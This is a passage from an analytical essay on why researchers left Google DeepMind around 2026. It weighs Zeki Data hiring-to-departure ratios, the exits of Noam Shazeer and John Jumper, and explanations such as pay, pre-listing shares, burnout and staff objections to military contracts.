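It is more reasonable to credit Kavukcuoglu than the reorganisation, because he had overseen Google's model development for more than a year. But that period included both the success of Gemini 3 and the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, so his performance is hard to judge too. The first Gemini model that Google plans, staffs and trains entirely under the new structure will be a fairer test.

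### Counting arrivals and departures

Zeki Data, a British data company, measured how well DeepMind attracts researchers. It used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, executives and interns. According to Nolan's article on the findings, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026.

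| Lab | Hires per departure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12 | Second quarter of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |

The other labs' figures cover 2025, before DeepMind's worst run of departures, so the table probably makes DeepMind look worse by comparison than figures for the same months would. DeepMind's latest figure covers a quarter that was only about half over when Zeki gathered the data. Its first figure comes from the quarter of the merger, and is too high if Zeki counted people from Google Brain as new arrivals.

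A lab's ratio of hires to departures also depends on how fast it grows. Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. If 10% of staff left each lab every year, DeepMind would need 3.7 hires per departure to grow at that rate, OpenAI 10.7 and Anthropic 16.2, even though researchers would be equally likely to leave all three. OpenAI's actual ratio is about half the 10.7 in this example, which suggests that it loses people faster than Anthropic does and that independence alone does not keep researchers at a lab.

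In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, and Zeki found no steeper drop at a major AI lab in any region. Some of the decline would have happened under any owner, because Anthropic and the French lab Mistral expanded in a market that DeepMind had dominated. Even if DeepMind had hired the same number of people in both periods, a 2.6-fold increase in total hiring in the region would have reduced its share by this much.

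Zeki also found that specialists in language models and systems that handle images or sound made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but the number of these specialists probably rose, because DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left. The lab also gained in robotics and machine learning for science, which suggests that Google was not simply giving up science for products. Google DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

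### Shazeer and Jumper

DeepMind lost two of its most famous scientists within a day of each other in June 2026, and a simple headcount gives each of them the same weight as a new graduate.

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped to build, and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion, about four times what it had paid for DeepMind, for a licence to Character.AI's technology, and Shazeer returned with some of his colleagues. He became a co-lead of Gemini, then left for OpenAI after less than two years. Google still had its licence, but no purchase could give it control of what Shazeer knew, a limit of ownership that Hart and Moore emphasise in their theory.

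John Jumper, who had led the work on AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. The *Financial Times* reported in July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the main AlphaFold paper's authors over the previous year, some to Gemini and others to scientific projects such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion. By August, 13 of the paper's 29 authors had left. That is equivalent to losing about 11% of the remaining authors each year since the paper came out in 2021, which is not obviously high for researchers in such high demand.

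The two cases don't have an obvious common cause. Jumper's field was losing people to other projects, but Shazeer helped run the project that Google cared about most. They left for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are at least as focused on selling language models as Google is, rather than for a research institute.

### Why researchers left

Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including that many researchers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies listed on the stock market. This reason is largely about ownership, because Google can offer shares in Alphabet but not in DeepMind alone. But someone who joins a lab shortly before it lists may get rich without inventing anything, so the shares can attract researchers without giving them the incentive in Aghion and Tirole's model.

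Pay is a simpler explanation for the departures, and it has little to do with independence. Meta and Microsoft made very large offers, and Google responded with retention bonuses and extra shares for some staff. According to Zeki, of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 14% to OpenAI and 21% to Meta, which is also a large corporation.

Burnout also counts against the simple prediction that researchers will work less hard after an acquisition because someone else owns the results. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time because the lab was always trying to catch up. Google replied that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had spoken publicly about their enthusiasm for the work. Competition and professional pride seem to have kept researchers working hard even though they did not own the results.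 But long hours do not guarantee invention, and people in a hurry have less time for ideas that may fail.

Some staff objected strongly to Google's military contracts. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June. A group of London staff began campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service and said it would negotiate in good faith. The dispute is about control, since researchers had no right to decide how Google used their models. But it can't explain most of the departures. OpenAI signed a similar deal and still attracted DeepMind's staff, although Anthropic, the most popular destination, had refused to drop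 its limits on military use.

Falling behind probably made all of these problems worse. Every current and former employee who spoke to Nolan about the August changes said that having to catch up twice in less than five years had hurt morale. Falling behind also made rivals' shares look more valuable and gave managers a reason to take people off other projects. But the departures may also have caused some of the delays, so the order of events does not show which caused which. A Google spokesperson said that people regularly move between technology companies and that Google was focused on attracting people who share DeepMind's mission.

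The next few years should help distinguish between these explanations. If falling behind was the main reason researchers left, Gemini 4's success should already be making it easier to keep them. If they left mainly for unlisted shares, departures should slow after OpenAI and Anthropic go public, and those two labs should start to lose the inventors who have become rich. If they left because they could no longer choose their work, people doing research unrelated to Gemini will keep leaving even while Gemini is ahead.
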